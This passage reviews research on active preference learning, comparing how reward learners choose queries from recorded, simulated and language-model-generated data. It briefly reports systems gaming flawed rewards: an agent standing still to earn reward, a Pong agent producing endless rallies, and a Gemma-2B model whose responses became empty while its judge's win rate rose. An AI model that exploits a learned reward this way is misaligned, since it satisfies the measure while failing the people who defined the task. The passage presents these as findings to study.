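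Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested how well modern language models recover from a skewed start. One task was to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of the comments. The first batch had 50 examples of this hate speech, all about Muslims, and 50 comments from outside the target class. With least-confidence sampling, a form of uncertainty sampling, the final classifier found only 2% of the hate speech against other religions. With a rule that picks comments unlike those already labelled, it found 55%. Least-confidence sampling and the other uncertainty-based rule, which selected comments by information gain using dropout, both did worse on these groups than random choice.

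The results were better on an easier task, where the target was news about world affairs or sport and the first batch contained no sport. Almost every rule found the sport articles. Both tasks involve labelling single texts, so the results may not carry over to pairwise comparisons.

How much the first batch matters also depends on the model. *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (2019) measured the overlap among the examples selected in three runs. On one dataset, the overlap for FastText, a small neural text classifier, was 77% when the runs started from different labels and 78% when they started from the same ones, so the starting labels hardly mattered. For naive Bayes, a simpler classifier, the overlap was 32% with different starting labels and 56% with the same ones.

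A larger random first batch is less likely to miss something, but it uses up labels that the learner could have chosen. *Consistency-based Semi-supervised Active Learning* (2019) notes this trade-off and suggests tracking accuracy on a separate labelled set, which also requires labels.

In *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains*, Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli (2025) address the extreme case, in which the learner starts with no comparisons. In benchmarks they cite from other areas, random selection beat well-known selection rules when there were no initial labels and the budget was small. They create the first labels by using principal component analysis to find the direction in which the items vary most, then ordering sampled pairs along it. After training on these pseudo-labels, the learner queries a simulated person. This method did better than active learning from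 a cold start on datasets about financial credibility, career success and socio-economic status.

This works if the main way items vary is also roughly what people care about. That is plausible for wealth, where many indicators rise together, but the researchers acknowledge that it lacks a firm theoretical basis. The approach also can't fill gaps in the pool. In the robot's logs, the number of spills doesn't vary, so the principal component gives spills a weight of zero.

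### Learning from given pairs and from chosen pairs

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study what a learner can achieve under a fixed data distribution. They assume a linear reward with m features and nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A passive learner receives random pairs from an unknown distribution, while an active learner constructs its own. They ask whether each can predict preferences and whether each can estimate the weights.

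If people label pairs without mistakes, a passive learner can predict their preferences efficiently. The number of labels it needs to get at most a fraction ε of new pairs wrong grows roughly like m/ε. This guarantee holds only if the new pairs come from the same distribution as the labeled ones, so it doesn't cover new behavior, such as a robot starting to spill drinks.

The weights may be impossible to learn from the same data. Suppose one item in every pair scores higher on every feature. Since no weight is negative, everyone prefers that item, whatever they care about most. The learner predicts every answer correctly but learns nothing about the weights.

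Noise changes both results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the one-sided pairs become informative because the learner can observe how often people choose the better item. If the items differ by 0.2 on one feature and 0.6 on another, people choose the better one 55% of the time if only the first feature matters and 65% if only the second does. Ge and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a passive learner can then estimate the weights efficiently if the feature differences vary enough in every direction. The robot's logs don't meet this condition. Noise also makes prediction harder. If the distribution consists of near-ties, the number of labels needed can grow exponentially with 1/ε.

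Without noise, an active learner can estimate the weights to within ε using on the order of m·log(√m/ε) questions. It searches one dimension at a time, and each question cuts the remaining range roughly in half. With ten features and an error of 0.01, this takes about 65 questions. If answers are noisy, the learner repeats each question and takes the majority answer. This requires more questions, but the number still grows only polynomially under the Bradley-Terry model.

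This result depends on query synthesis, because the active learner can construct an item with any features. Ge and colleagues present it as evidence that selecting queries is valuable, but if the learner had to choose from the pool of one-sided pairs, then without noise it would learn as little about the weights as the passive learner does, whichever pairs it picked.

### Learning about behaviour outside the pool

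A learner can sometimes work out preferences for behaviour that nobody has recorded. Shin and colleagues had logs of a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze. The person giving preferences wanted the robot to orbit counter-clockwise, but none of the logs showed a complete orbit. From comparisons of short segments, the learner learned which movements the person liked at each place, and the robot then joined these movements into an orbit.

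This is consistent with the ceiling argument, which limits what the learner can know about the parts of a trajectory, not which whole trajectories it can judge. With a linear reward, the learner can predict the preference for a new pair if the pair's feature difference is a combination of those in the pool. The orbit was new, but every part of it was in the logs, whereas no combination of spill-free deliveries produces a spill. Joining segments also assumes that a trajectory's value is the sum of its parts' values, which fails if the person cares about how the parts fit together.

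Good features can also let the learner infer preferences about outcomes missing from the dataset. If the robot had a feature for mess that counted crumbs, wet footprints and spills, and the logs contained crumbs, the learner could learn that the person dislikes mess and avoid spills without having seen one. This relies on the person minding spills and crumbs in the proportions built into the feature.

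Features can also mislead the learner if they always occur together in the pool. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, simulated an agent that walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water coincides with success. A learner may conclude that the person wants still water, and the agent can then earn reward by standing still anywhere.

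Perfect correlation between two features also leaves a direction unseen. If the features always change by the same amount, every feature difference points along (1, 1), so no query in the pool tests the direction (1, −1). With an isotropic prior, the learner splits the weight equally between the features, even if the person cares about only one.

In some of the six tasks that Chen and colleagues designed, a minority of recordings broke the correlation (for example, the goal was in its usual place only 90% of the time), so better questions could have helped. Even so, selecting pairs by information gain or volume removal often gave results statistically indistinguishable from those of the standard method. A method that built a complete ranking of the selected recordings had higher average scores in five of the six tasks, but the evidence for this improvement is weak because each task had only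 five runs.

The derivation for unseen directions also assumed an isotropic prior, which treats the weights as unrelated. But people who care about speed may tend to mind spills less. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that if the prior links two parameters, data about one can change beliefs about the other. If the weights on speed and spills have correlation ρ and the robot learns the weight on speed exactly, the standard deviation for the weight on spills falls from 5 to 5√(1 − ρ²). This is 4.3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 2.2 for 0.9.

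Asking more questions won't reduce the remaining uncertainty. Florens and Simoni give the general rule that once a learner knows everything the data can identify, the data don't change its beliefs about the rest. The drop in standard deviation from 5 to 2.2 comes from an assumption about how people's preferences vary, so it is only as reliable as that assumption. With a correlation of 0.9 and a speed weight of 1, the robot estimates the weight on spills at +0.9. It has become more confident, but its estimate has moved further from the true value of −5, which was one standard deviation away before the first question and is now 2.7 standard deviations away.

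The designer could avoid this by setting a negative prior mean for spills, since people are known to dislike them. For preferences that nobody can guess in advance, the pool needs new behaviour. Under the original prior, adding a single staged spill would let the robot ask a question that provides about 0.57 bits of information about spill preferences, while comparisons among its 10,000 logged deliveries provide none.

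## Experiments with fixed and newly generated trajectories

A learner can get behaviour missing from its pool of trajectories by letting the agent act or by simulating the results of its actions. Experiments have compared both methods with choosing better pairs from existing recordings. In most of these experiments, a program with a known reward function answers the queries, so the results measure how fast a learner improves when the answers are close to ideal.

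### Random queries and early labels

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) was an early large test of query selection with neural networks. The learner trained three reward networks, sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, and asked about the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time, using simulated answers. Each result averages five runs with 700 answers for the robot tasks, or three runs with 5,500 answers for the Atari games.

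One version picked its pairs at random. It did better than the original on some tasks, so selecting by disagreement had made performance worse there. This may be partly because three networks give only a rough estimate of uncertainty.

Another version, which collected all its labels at the start of training, did badly. An agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so a reward network trained on early clips captured only part of the true reward, and the agent then optimised for that part. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Clips of an untrained player presumably show many points lost and few won, so the network could not have learned much about scoring from them, however they were chosen.

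The standard version spread its labels over the whole of training. For Atari, it collected 500 of its 5,500 labels on an untrained agent's behaviour, then requested the rest at a decreasing rate. Contractors didn't keep to this schedule, and labels that arrive in bursts can cover a narrow range of behaviour. The researchers suggest this as one reason why a set of human labels often worked only about as well as a set of simulated labels 40% smaller. The other reasons they suggest are labelling mistakes and inconsistency between contractors.

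### Choosing pairs from recordings

Shin and colleagues first checked whether standard datasets could test reward learning. They replaced every reward with zero or a constant, then trained policies on the altered data. For one dataset of a hopping robot, the policy scored 1,127 with a constant reward and 1,046 with the true one. Methods that learn from recordings tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, so if that behaviour is good, the reward hardly matters. But in a medium-sized maze, a constant reward lowered the score from 135 to 31. Shin and colleagues based their main comparison on five tasks where uninformative rewards clearly lowered scores.

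The learner started with random pairs (five in the mazes, 50 for a running robot) and then chose the rest. The table gives the resulting performance on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement, ensemble | Information gain, ensemble | Disagreement, dropout | Information gain, dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
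| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random choice on four tasks and lost on traffic merging. Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that it beat random choice on all five, which contradicts this table and their own account of the merging task. Each figure averages only three runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The evidence against dropout is more consistent. Dropout lost to random choice in nine of ten comparisons and was also the weakest method in Zhou and Biyik's experiments.

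Shin and colleagues also report results for eleven datasets outside the main comparison. Selecting queries by disagreement beat random selection on ten of them, but by less than five points on six of those ten. These results are weak evidence because uninformative rewards barely reduced performance on those datasets.

The recordings were more useful for teaching new behaviour. In the orbiting example from the previous section, one of the researchers supplied the comparisons, and six participants in a pilot study later taught the robot nearly the same orbit. In another test, the learner had 1,000 random 200-step recordings of a cart with a hinged pole. The pole swung counter-clockwise, with the cart in view, for an average of 72 steps in the recordings and 190 under the learned policy. Balancing the pole was harder, but the average rose from 23 steps to 111.

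The pilot study also tested query selection with real people. Each participant answered 100 random queries, and the learner then selected from those. Ensemble disagreement again did best, scoring 122.6 in the medium maze, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Pooling all six participants' answers produced a better policy than most participants' answers alone. Shin and colleagues think the individual pools were too small, which fits the earlier argument that selection helps little when the budget is close to the pool's size.

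In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a set of tools and benchmarks for learning from human feedback, a learner trained on crowdsourced answers also did better when it chose pairs by disagreement than when it used random pairs. The disagreement-based learner began with 20 random pairs and chose the other 80 in two rounds, which required retraining between rounds.

### Ten queries from a fixed dataset

More recent work casts doubt on disagreement when the budget is very small. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, allow only ten queries per task. Like the method of Lindner and colleagues, theirs aims at information about the best policy, but it draws its pairs from recordings. It trains several reward functions on the answers so far, and for each one a value function V, which predicts the total future reward. It then looks for the pair of trajectories, A and B, and the two value functions with the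 largest

|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

Suppose V₁ gives A 10 and B 4, while V₂ gives A 5 and B 9. The score is |5 − (−5)| = 10, because the two functions disagree strongly about which is better. If V₂ instead gives A 5 and B −1, both functions put A ahead by 6 and the score is zero. A constant difference between two value functions doesn't affect the score, and comparisons couldn't reveal it.

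Yang and colleagues compared this rule with random choice and disagreement on seven tasks with a simulated robot arm, keeping the rest of the method the same. The average scores were 58 for random choice, 57 for disagreement and 83 for the new rule. Much of the lead comes from two tasks:

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Value differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserting a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
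| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average of the other five | 72.8 | 73.9 | 85.4 |

For sweeping, a policy trained with a reward of zero everywhere scored 29.0. Answers to ten randomly chosen queries were therefore no better than none, and answers to ten queries chosen by disagreement were apparently worse. Ten comparisons can provide at most 10 bits, so a learner that uses them on parts of the reward that don't affect the best policy has none left for the parts that do.

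In a wider comparison on ten robot-arm tasks, the method of Lindner and colleagues also did well, averaging 57, compared with 67 for OPRIDE and 30 for the disagreement method of Shin and colleagues. These methods differ in more than how they select queries, so the seven-task comparison is better evidence about selection. Both results support the earlier argument for asking about policies instead of the whole reward function.

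### Simulating new trajectories from recordings

Pace and colleagues apply the same idea to trajectories that nobody has recorded. Their method, Sim-OPRL, works as follows.

1. Train several models of the environment on different resamples of the recordings. Where their predictions differ, the learner treats the model as unreliable.
2. Train several reward functions on the answers so far.
3. For each reward function, find the policy that earns the most reward in the simulated environment, after a penalty for entering unreliable regions. These are the candidate policies.
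4. Simulate ten trajectories under each candidate, and ask about the pair whose preference is most uncertain.
5. Add the answer and return to step 2. When the budget runs out, choose a policy by its predicted reward, minus penalties for uncertainty about the environment and about the reward.

The learner is thus optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about the environment. It seeks trajectories that might earn high rewards, but only where the model can predict what would happen. In a small test problem, performance fell when Pace and colleagues removed the pessimism from either the simulated queries or the final policy.

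### The two sources of error

To see what simulation gains, start with a learner that picks its queries from the recordings. With high probability, the reward it loses relative to the best policy is at most

ε_T + 2ακC_R √(cL/N)

The first term, ε_T, comes from errors in the environment model, and the second from errors in the learned reward. N is the number of comparisons, c is a constant, and L grows with the complexity of the possible reward functions. κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), so it grows when some comparisons are very lopsided. It is 4 if every comparison is a tie, but about 57 if rewards can differ by 4.

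More queries don't reduce ε_T, because it doesn't depend on N. It shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded steps, and it grows if the recordings rarely cover the situations the best policy would encounter. The loss can still fall below ε_T, because the two kinds of error can cancel. Pace and colleagues construct a case in which a cautious planner given the true reward picks the wrong action, while one given a poor estimate of the reward scores the actions equally and may pick the right one.

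C_R measures how well the recordings cover comparisons that involve the best policy's trajectories. It is the average uncertainty about preferences in those comparisons, divided by the average uncertainty about pairs in the recordings. To keep the second term constant, N must grow with the square of C_R, so a C_R of 3 requires nine times as many comparisons as a C_R of 1. The required N also scales with the square of α, which active selection can lower from 1, so an α of 0.8 saves 36% of the comparisons.

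For simulated queries, the bound becomes

ε_T + 2κ√(cL/N)

C_R disappears because the learner no longer depends on the recordings for its queries. As long as the learner hasn't ruled out the true reward function, its candidates include the policy that would be best in the simulated environment under that reward. The learner queries the pair of candidates whose preference is most uncertain, so it can't be more uncertain about the best policy than about the pair it queries. Each answer directly reduces that uncertainty.

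Simulation removes only this dependence on coverage. The model still comes from the recordings, so poor coverage still raises ε_T.

### How many comparisons simulation saves

Pace and colleagues counted the comparisons needed to reach a score of 80, on a scale where the best policy scores 100. The Star MDP is a toy problem with five states, and the sepsis task simulates the treatment of patients in intensive care. The table gives averages over six experiments.

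| Task | Uncertain pairs from recordings | Simulated pairs | Pairs from the real environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star MDP | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Learning from random pairs of recorded trajectories took 32, 105, 92 and 108 comparisons on the first four tasks. Picking uncertain pairs reduced the number of comparisons by 34% to 42% on three of these tasks. It made almost no difference on the Star MDP, where simulating new trajectories reduced the number by 87%. Every recorded trajectory in the Star MDP passes through the same bad state, so the state's penalty mostly cancels when a person compares any two of them. A simulated trajectory can avoid that state, so one comparison can test it directly.

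The Star MDP was built to illustrate this problem, so the savings of 23% to 30% on the next three tasks are probably more typical. The baseline was also weaker than it could have been because, to save computation, it chose the most uncertain of only 45 pairs each time. If 1% of pairs are valuable, a sample of 45 has only a 36% chance of containing one, so a wider search of the recordings might have narrowed the gap.

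The last column is for a learner that tries its candidate policies in the real environment and uses the results to improve its model. In the sepsis simulation, it needs a third as many comparisons as Sim-OPRL. The difference roughly measures how many extra comparisons Sim-OPRL needs because its model is imperfect, although nobody could experiment on real patients this way.

### Larger and better recordings

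In the Star MDP, Pace and colleagues also varied the number of recordings. With few recordings, the environment model was poor and the learner needed many more comparisons. Simulated queries and uncertain pairs from the recordings both worked better as the dataset grew.

Experiments on the running robot tested recordings of different quality, taken from a random policy, a mediocre policy, and a mixture of mediocre and expert behaviour.

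| Source of recordings | Random pairs | Uncertain pairs | Simulated pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random policy | 108 | 71 | 50 |
| Mediocre policy | 63 | 49 | 36 |
| Mediocre and expert | 47 | 45 | 30 |

Better recordings helped every method, and random choice most. With the best recordings, uncertain pairs saved only two comparisons out of 47. Active selection still had an advantage earlier in learning. After 30 comparisons, the policy scored 57 with random pairs, 72 with uncertain pairs and 80 with simulated pairs, though the confidence intervals for 72 and 80 overlap. When all the recordings came from a random policy, the scores for uncertain and simulated pairs were about the same, at 47 and 49.

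When every trajectory in the Star MDP followed the best policy, they were all nearly the same, so comparing them taught the learner very little.

### Tuning a controller

Query synthesis is easier if engineers already have a reliable simulator, as they often do in industrial control. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, study model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short way ahead at every time step and picks the action that minimises an objective function. Engineers usually find the objective's many weights by trial and error, but here the learner infers them from comparisons of the resulting motion.

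The test system was three masses joined by springs, with motors pushing on the outer two. A program compared trajectories and labelled the one that brought the masses to rest sooner as preferred, breaking ties in favour of the one with the gentler push. The learner started with 20 labelled pairs, produced by ten controllers with random weights, and then requested 20 more comparisons.

The first of the two methods chose from a pool of 280 pairs. It scored each pair by multiplying the uncertainty of the answer by a distance that combined how far the pair was from those already labelled and how far apart its two trajectories were. The second distance keeps pairs of nearly identical trajectories from getting the top score. Combining the two distances generally worked better than using either alone.

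The other method generated new pairs. It picked a starting position far from the earlier ones, ran the newest controller from there, and compared the result with a run of a randomly chosen older controller. If learning was going well, the newest controller should win the comparison.

With 40 labels, both methods beat random selection and all ten original controllers, and matched a controller trained on all 300 available labels. Across 200 new starting positions, the program ranked the pool-based controller above the 300-label one 101 times and the synthesis-based controller above it 98 times. The synthesis-based controller took slightly longer to settle on average (9.6 steps against 8.9) but pushed more gently when settling times were tied.

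The count of 40 leaves out some feedback. After each question, the researchers fitted the weights twice and kept the version with the shorter worst-case settling time. A person would have had to make that choice, which adds at least 20 comparisons, though the total would still be far below 300. El Hasnaouy and colleagues also warn that the synthesis method doesn't deliberately explore new kinds of controller, so it can get stuck on a mediocre one. In this experiment, constructing queries had no clear advantage over choosing them well from a varied pool.

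### Looking for mistakes in the learned reward

Reddy and colleagues synthesise hypothetical trajectories as queries. Some maximise the disagreement among reward networks, while others maximise the predicted reward, minimise it, or differ as much as possible from earlier queries. Their agent learned about a trap it had never visited. The simulated users label single steps as good, unsafe or neutral, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about comparisons.

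Queries that maximise the predicted reward expose mistakes before the agent acts on them. In the navigation task, the early reward model rated the far corner highest, so the learner asked the user about it, and the user labelled it neutral. The same kind of query might expose the confusion between still water and success described in the previous section, because if the reward model rated still water highly, the query would show the agent standing still.

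The most important purpose varied by task. Removing the uncertainty queries hurt learning in digit recognition and navigation. In a car racing game, removing the queries with the lowest predicted reward hurt learning most. Those queries showed the car leaving the road, which rarely happened in the ordinary training data.

The learner also learned faster from optimised queries than from random samples from the same generative model, so the benefit doesn't come only from having a simulator. But the advantage over real trajectories depended on testing in a different environment from the one used for training. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation models in their training environment, synthetic queries did no better than real trajectories, and sometimes worse. Generating new trajectories can therefore waste questions when the pool already contains the relevant behaviour.

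### Realism, model error and safety

A search for the most informative trajectory can produce one that makes no sense to a person, as with the unreadable characters in the 1992 handwriting project. Reddy and colleagues control this by maximising

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) is how useful the trajectory τ should be and p(τ) is how likely it is under the generative model. A high λ keeps queries realistic, and a low λ lets them stray.

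The best value of λ differed between tasks. In navigation, the learner had to ask about impossible jumps to find out about the trap, so λ = 0 worked and strict realism failed. An intermediate value worked best for digit recognition, and the most realistic setting worked best for car racing. In car racing, even high values of λ produced incomprehensible driving at first, so the researchers started every query from a recorded state and restricted how the simulated future could unfold.

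Simulated users probably make unrealistic queries look better than they are, since a program can label even a strange state that a person might have to guess about. None of the experiments with synthetic trajectories measured how well people understand them. This matters for the sepsis task, where Pace and colleagues see an advantage in showing clinicians synthetic patients because hospitals restrict access to real records. A clinician who finds a synthetic patient implausible may judge the plausibility instead of the treatment.

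Errors in the environment model can make a plan fail even when the learned reward is right. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a robot can carry six glasses at full speed. A person who compares that trajectory with a slower one still gives a valid answer about which outcome they prefer, so the learned reward can be right even though the trajectory could never happen. But a robot that plans with this model will try to carry six glasses at full speed, and it will drop them. More comparisons can't correct the model, which is why ε_T stays in the bound.

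Synthetic queries are safer than real ones because the agent simulates dangerous behaviour instead of carrying it out. Training the model that generates them can still be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues mostly used random exploration, which could reach unsafe states on a real machine. They argue that one model can be reused for many later tasks, which spreads the risk of training across them, and suggest training on safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead.

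The problem of missing behaviour returns when all the demonstrations are safe. In the navigation task, the researchers wrote the rules of motion by hand, so the model could simulate the agent anywhere, including in the trap. But a model trained only on the 10,000 spill-free deliveries has no examples of a glass tipping over. To simulate a spill, it would need information from another source, such as a physics engine or data from another robot's accidents.

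## Active selection against random choice in language model training

New behaviour is easier to generate with a language model than with a robot, because a language model can write any number of responses to a prompt without a simulator. People can usually understand the responses. The learner may choose the prompt, the two responses to compare, or both. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, and 100 responses make 4,950.

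The pairs can also come from a fixed dataset of comparisons that people have already made. Researchers hide the answers and reveal only those the learner requests, which tests a selection rule on real human preferences without hiring anyone. Newly generated responses have no human judgments yet, so most experiments that use them have a reward model or another language model choose the preferred response.

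Language models also start with a strong prior, because pretraining has given them useful features. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, cite a project that trained a model to continue text in a particular style. After the model had trained on only 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its output to the original model's 88% of the time. When so few labels are enough, there are fewer for active selection to save. Harder tasks still need many labels. Learning to summarise took close to 100,000 comparisons, or over four years of full-time work at five minutes per comparison.

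### Ensembles that agree too much

Gleave and Irving tested active selection on 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The learner repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random and asked about one of them, up to a total of 4,096 labels. It chose by uncertainty sampling, by ensemble disagreement, or by a form of Thompson sampling, which picks one network from the ensemble at random and takes the item that network scores highest. None of the three methods predicted people's choices significantly better than random selection.

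They suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because some pairs have much noisier answers than others, the flaw described earlier. They attribute the failure of disagreement sampling to the ensemble, whose members tended to make the same mistakes because each was a copy of the same pretrained network with a new final layer. To check this, they trained a model on all the labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and measured how well disagreement predicted an ensemble's errors. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, even with 42 members, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's overall probabilities were well calibrated, so they could be used to predict how often it would be wrong, but not to identify which errors more labels would correct.

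The experiment's design also limited how much selection could help. If 1% of the pairs were especially valuable, only 15% of the 16-pair shortlists would contain one. Gleave and Irving point out that new pairs of summaries might be more informative than those in the dataset. Even when trained on all 92,858 labels, a network of the same size agreed with people only 62% of the time, 12 points better than guessing. With five runs per method, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

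### Too many questions about the same prompt

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used the same Reddit data in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* and also found that plain information gain did no better than random choice. This was true even when the features came from a larger model, with 140 billion parameters.

They attribute the failure partly to redundancy. The pool has only about 14,000 different prompts, or between six and seven pairs per prompt, and the learner chose its questions in batches. Only about 70% of the prompts in a batch chosen by information gain were distinct. Their remedy is to score each pair by

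I + λ(log D − ψ(n + 1)/d)

where I is the information gain and λ sets the weight of the second term. D measures how far the prompt is from its nearest neighbours in a space of d features, n counts the nearby prompts that the learner has already selected, and ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. An isolated prompt therefore gets a high score, and a prompt's score falls as the learner selects others like it. The learner updates n after every pick, so the second term spreads out the questions within a batch.

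This rule needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict preferences equally well on Reddit. On summaries of news articles, which the learner never trained on, it needed 68% fewer. Plain information gain also beat random choice on the news articles. These are some of the best results with real human answers, but they measure only how well the model predicts preferences. Melo and colleagues didn't use that model to train a language model.

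Redundancy probably explains less of the earlier negative result, because Gleave and Irving's learner was given only 16 random pairs at a time and so had less opportunity to fill a batch with similar ones.

Label noise limits both experiments. Melo and colleagues put agreement between labellers in such datasets at 60% to 75%. If all pairs were equally hard and labellers disagreed only because of random mistakes, an answer could carry at most 0.15 bits at 60% agreement and 0.40 bits at 75%.

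### Information from a single network

D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the Fisher information, so it favours varied batches without a separate diversity term. It also does not require an ensemble. Shen and colleagues apply it to the last layer of a reward network.

The experiments compared eight methods for choosing pairs on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using features from three language models. In each round, the learner received 20,000 candidate pairs from 500 random prompts, each with ten stored responses. It selected 125 to 1,000 pairs, and an existing reward model supplied the answers. Two versions of D-optimal design ranked new responses most accurately, picked the best responses and varied least between runs. They outperformed methods including information gain for batches and a rule that picks the pair with the largest predicted reward gap. On another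 fixed dataset, the greedy rule in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* also beat random choice.

Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts usually made labelling more efficient, especially for uncertainty sampling. Such comparisons can also reveal the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. But a person might struggle to compare a poem with tax advice, whereas a reward model can give each response a score.

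According to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Kveton and colleagues (2025) adapted D-optimal design to direct preference optimisation, with a worst-case guarantee on the error in estimated reward gaps, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2025) combined D-optimal design with randomised exploration.

### Choosing the largest reward margin

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on comparisons, making preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, without a separate reward model. The trained model nevertheless implies a reward for each response y to a prompt x,

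r(x, y) = c · log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))

where p and p₀ are the response's probabilities under the current and starting models, and c is a constant.

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses this implicit reward to choose pairs. The current model generates two responses to each of several thousand prompts, and the learner queries the 128 pairs with the largest reward margin. With c = 0.2, if training has made one response 100 times as likely and halved the probability of the other, the margin is 0.2 × log 200, or about 1.1. A second version first uses entropy to select the prompts for which the model's output is most uncertain.

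They trained two models with about 800 million parameters each, one to complete film reviews positively and the other to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 answered the queries and judged the results. The table gives win rates averaged over nine runs, against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit.

| Task | Labels | Random | Largest margin | Entropy, then margin |
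| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

For reviews, 512 labels chosen by the combined rule worked about as well as 768 random ones. As the number of labels increased, the margin rule's advantage shrank for reviews but grew for summaries. The rules made no clear difference in the first batch of 128, when the current and starting models were the same, so every implicit reward was zero.

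Muldrew and colleagues argue that choosing pairs with large margins helps find predictions that are confidently wrong, and the selected pairs did include many of these. DPO weights each pair by the probability the model had assigned to the opposite answer. With a margin of 4, the weight is 0.98 if the answer contradicts the model's prediction and 0.02 if it agrees. A predicted tie has a weight of 0.5 either way, so large-margin pairs get more weight on average only if the model is wrong on more than half of such pairs.

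Choosing pairs with large margins may also help simply by filtering out pairs from which the model can learn almost nothing. A label's effect on training depends on how different the two responses are as well as on the weight, and nearly identical responses usually have similar rewards.

*CoAct* (2026) includes this rule as a baseline but describes it as selecting the pairs with the smallest margins, the reverse of the original.

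### Newer models and more labels

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the combined version on newer models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The three tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples each. After initial training on preferred responses, each model trained with DPO for 625 steps on its own fresh responses. The batch size was 64 and each sample was used for four updates, which implies about 10,000 labels per run.

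The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to the GPT-5 family, and included Skywork, a strong reward model, and Beaver, which specialises in safety. They supplied the labels and also scored each trained model against its starting version. The table counts how often each method had the higher average win rate over three runs, across every combination of task, model and judge that Oh and colleagues report.

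| Judge | Active selection higher | Random choice higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 |
| DeBERTa | 2 | 7 |
| Skywork | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 family | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 17 |

Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but some are large. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B won 85% of the time after training on random pairs and 66% after active selection. With GPT-5 judging instruction following, Qwen2.5-7B won 55% of the time after training on random pairs and 49% after active selection, so active selection left it no better than the starting model.

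Active selection also took 20.2 times as long as random choice. A full cycle of writing responses, selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. The extra time is hard to justify when a program can label pairs quickly. If each label took an expert several minutes, the extra computing time could be worthwhile, but only if active selection reduced the number of labels needed.

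### Less collapse in Gemma-2B

Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, because training can raise a model's win rate with its judge while reducing its general ability. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the model's responses got shorter until all 16 in a sample were empty, yet its win rate rose above 70%.

Active selection seemed to prevent such collapses when Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness. The model's average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa with random pairs, but with active selection it rose by 0.1 under Beaver and fell by only 0.4 under DeBERTa.

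Each of these averages comes from three runs, and results vary widely between runs. The Beaver result, with a standard deviation of 15.9, is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two losing almost nothing. The benefit didn't carry over to instruction following, where Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average under Skywork with either method, and Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under DeBERTa with active selection but gained 1.1 with random pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variation in fragile settings, but they state in their abstract that it fails to mitigate the collapse.

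### What the margin rule does not test

Oh et al. call their method uncertainty-based, but its margin rule selects pairs where the model is confident. If that confidence is justified, the answers are predictable and provide little information. Uncertainty sampling would rank the pairs in the opposite order.

The margin also comes from a single model instead of several plausible reward functions, so it can't distinguish a well-established preference from a confident guess. The entropy step can't make this distinction either, because it measures uncertainty about what to write, which can be high for a poem request even if the model knows exactly what kind of poem people like. The score also sums log probabilities over the whole response, which favours prompts that call for long answers.

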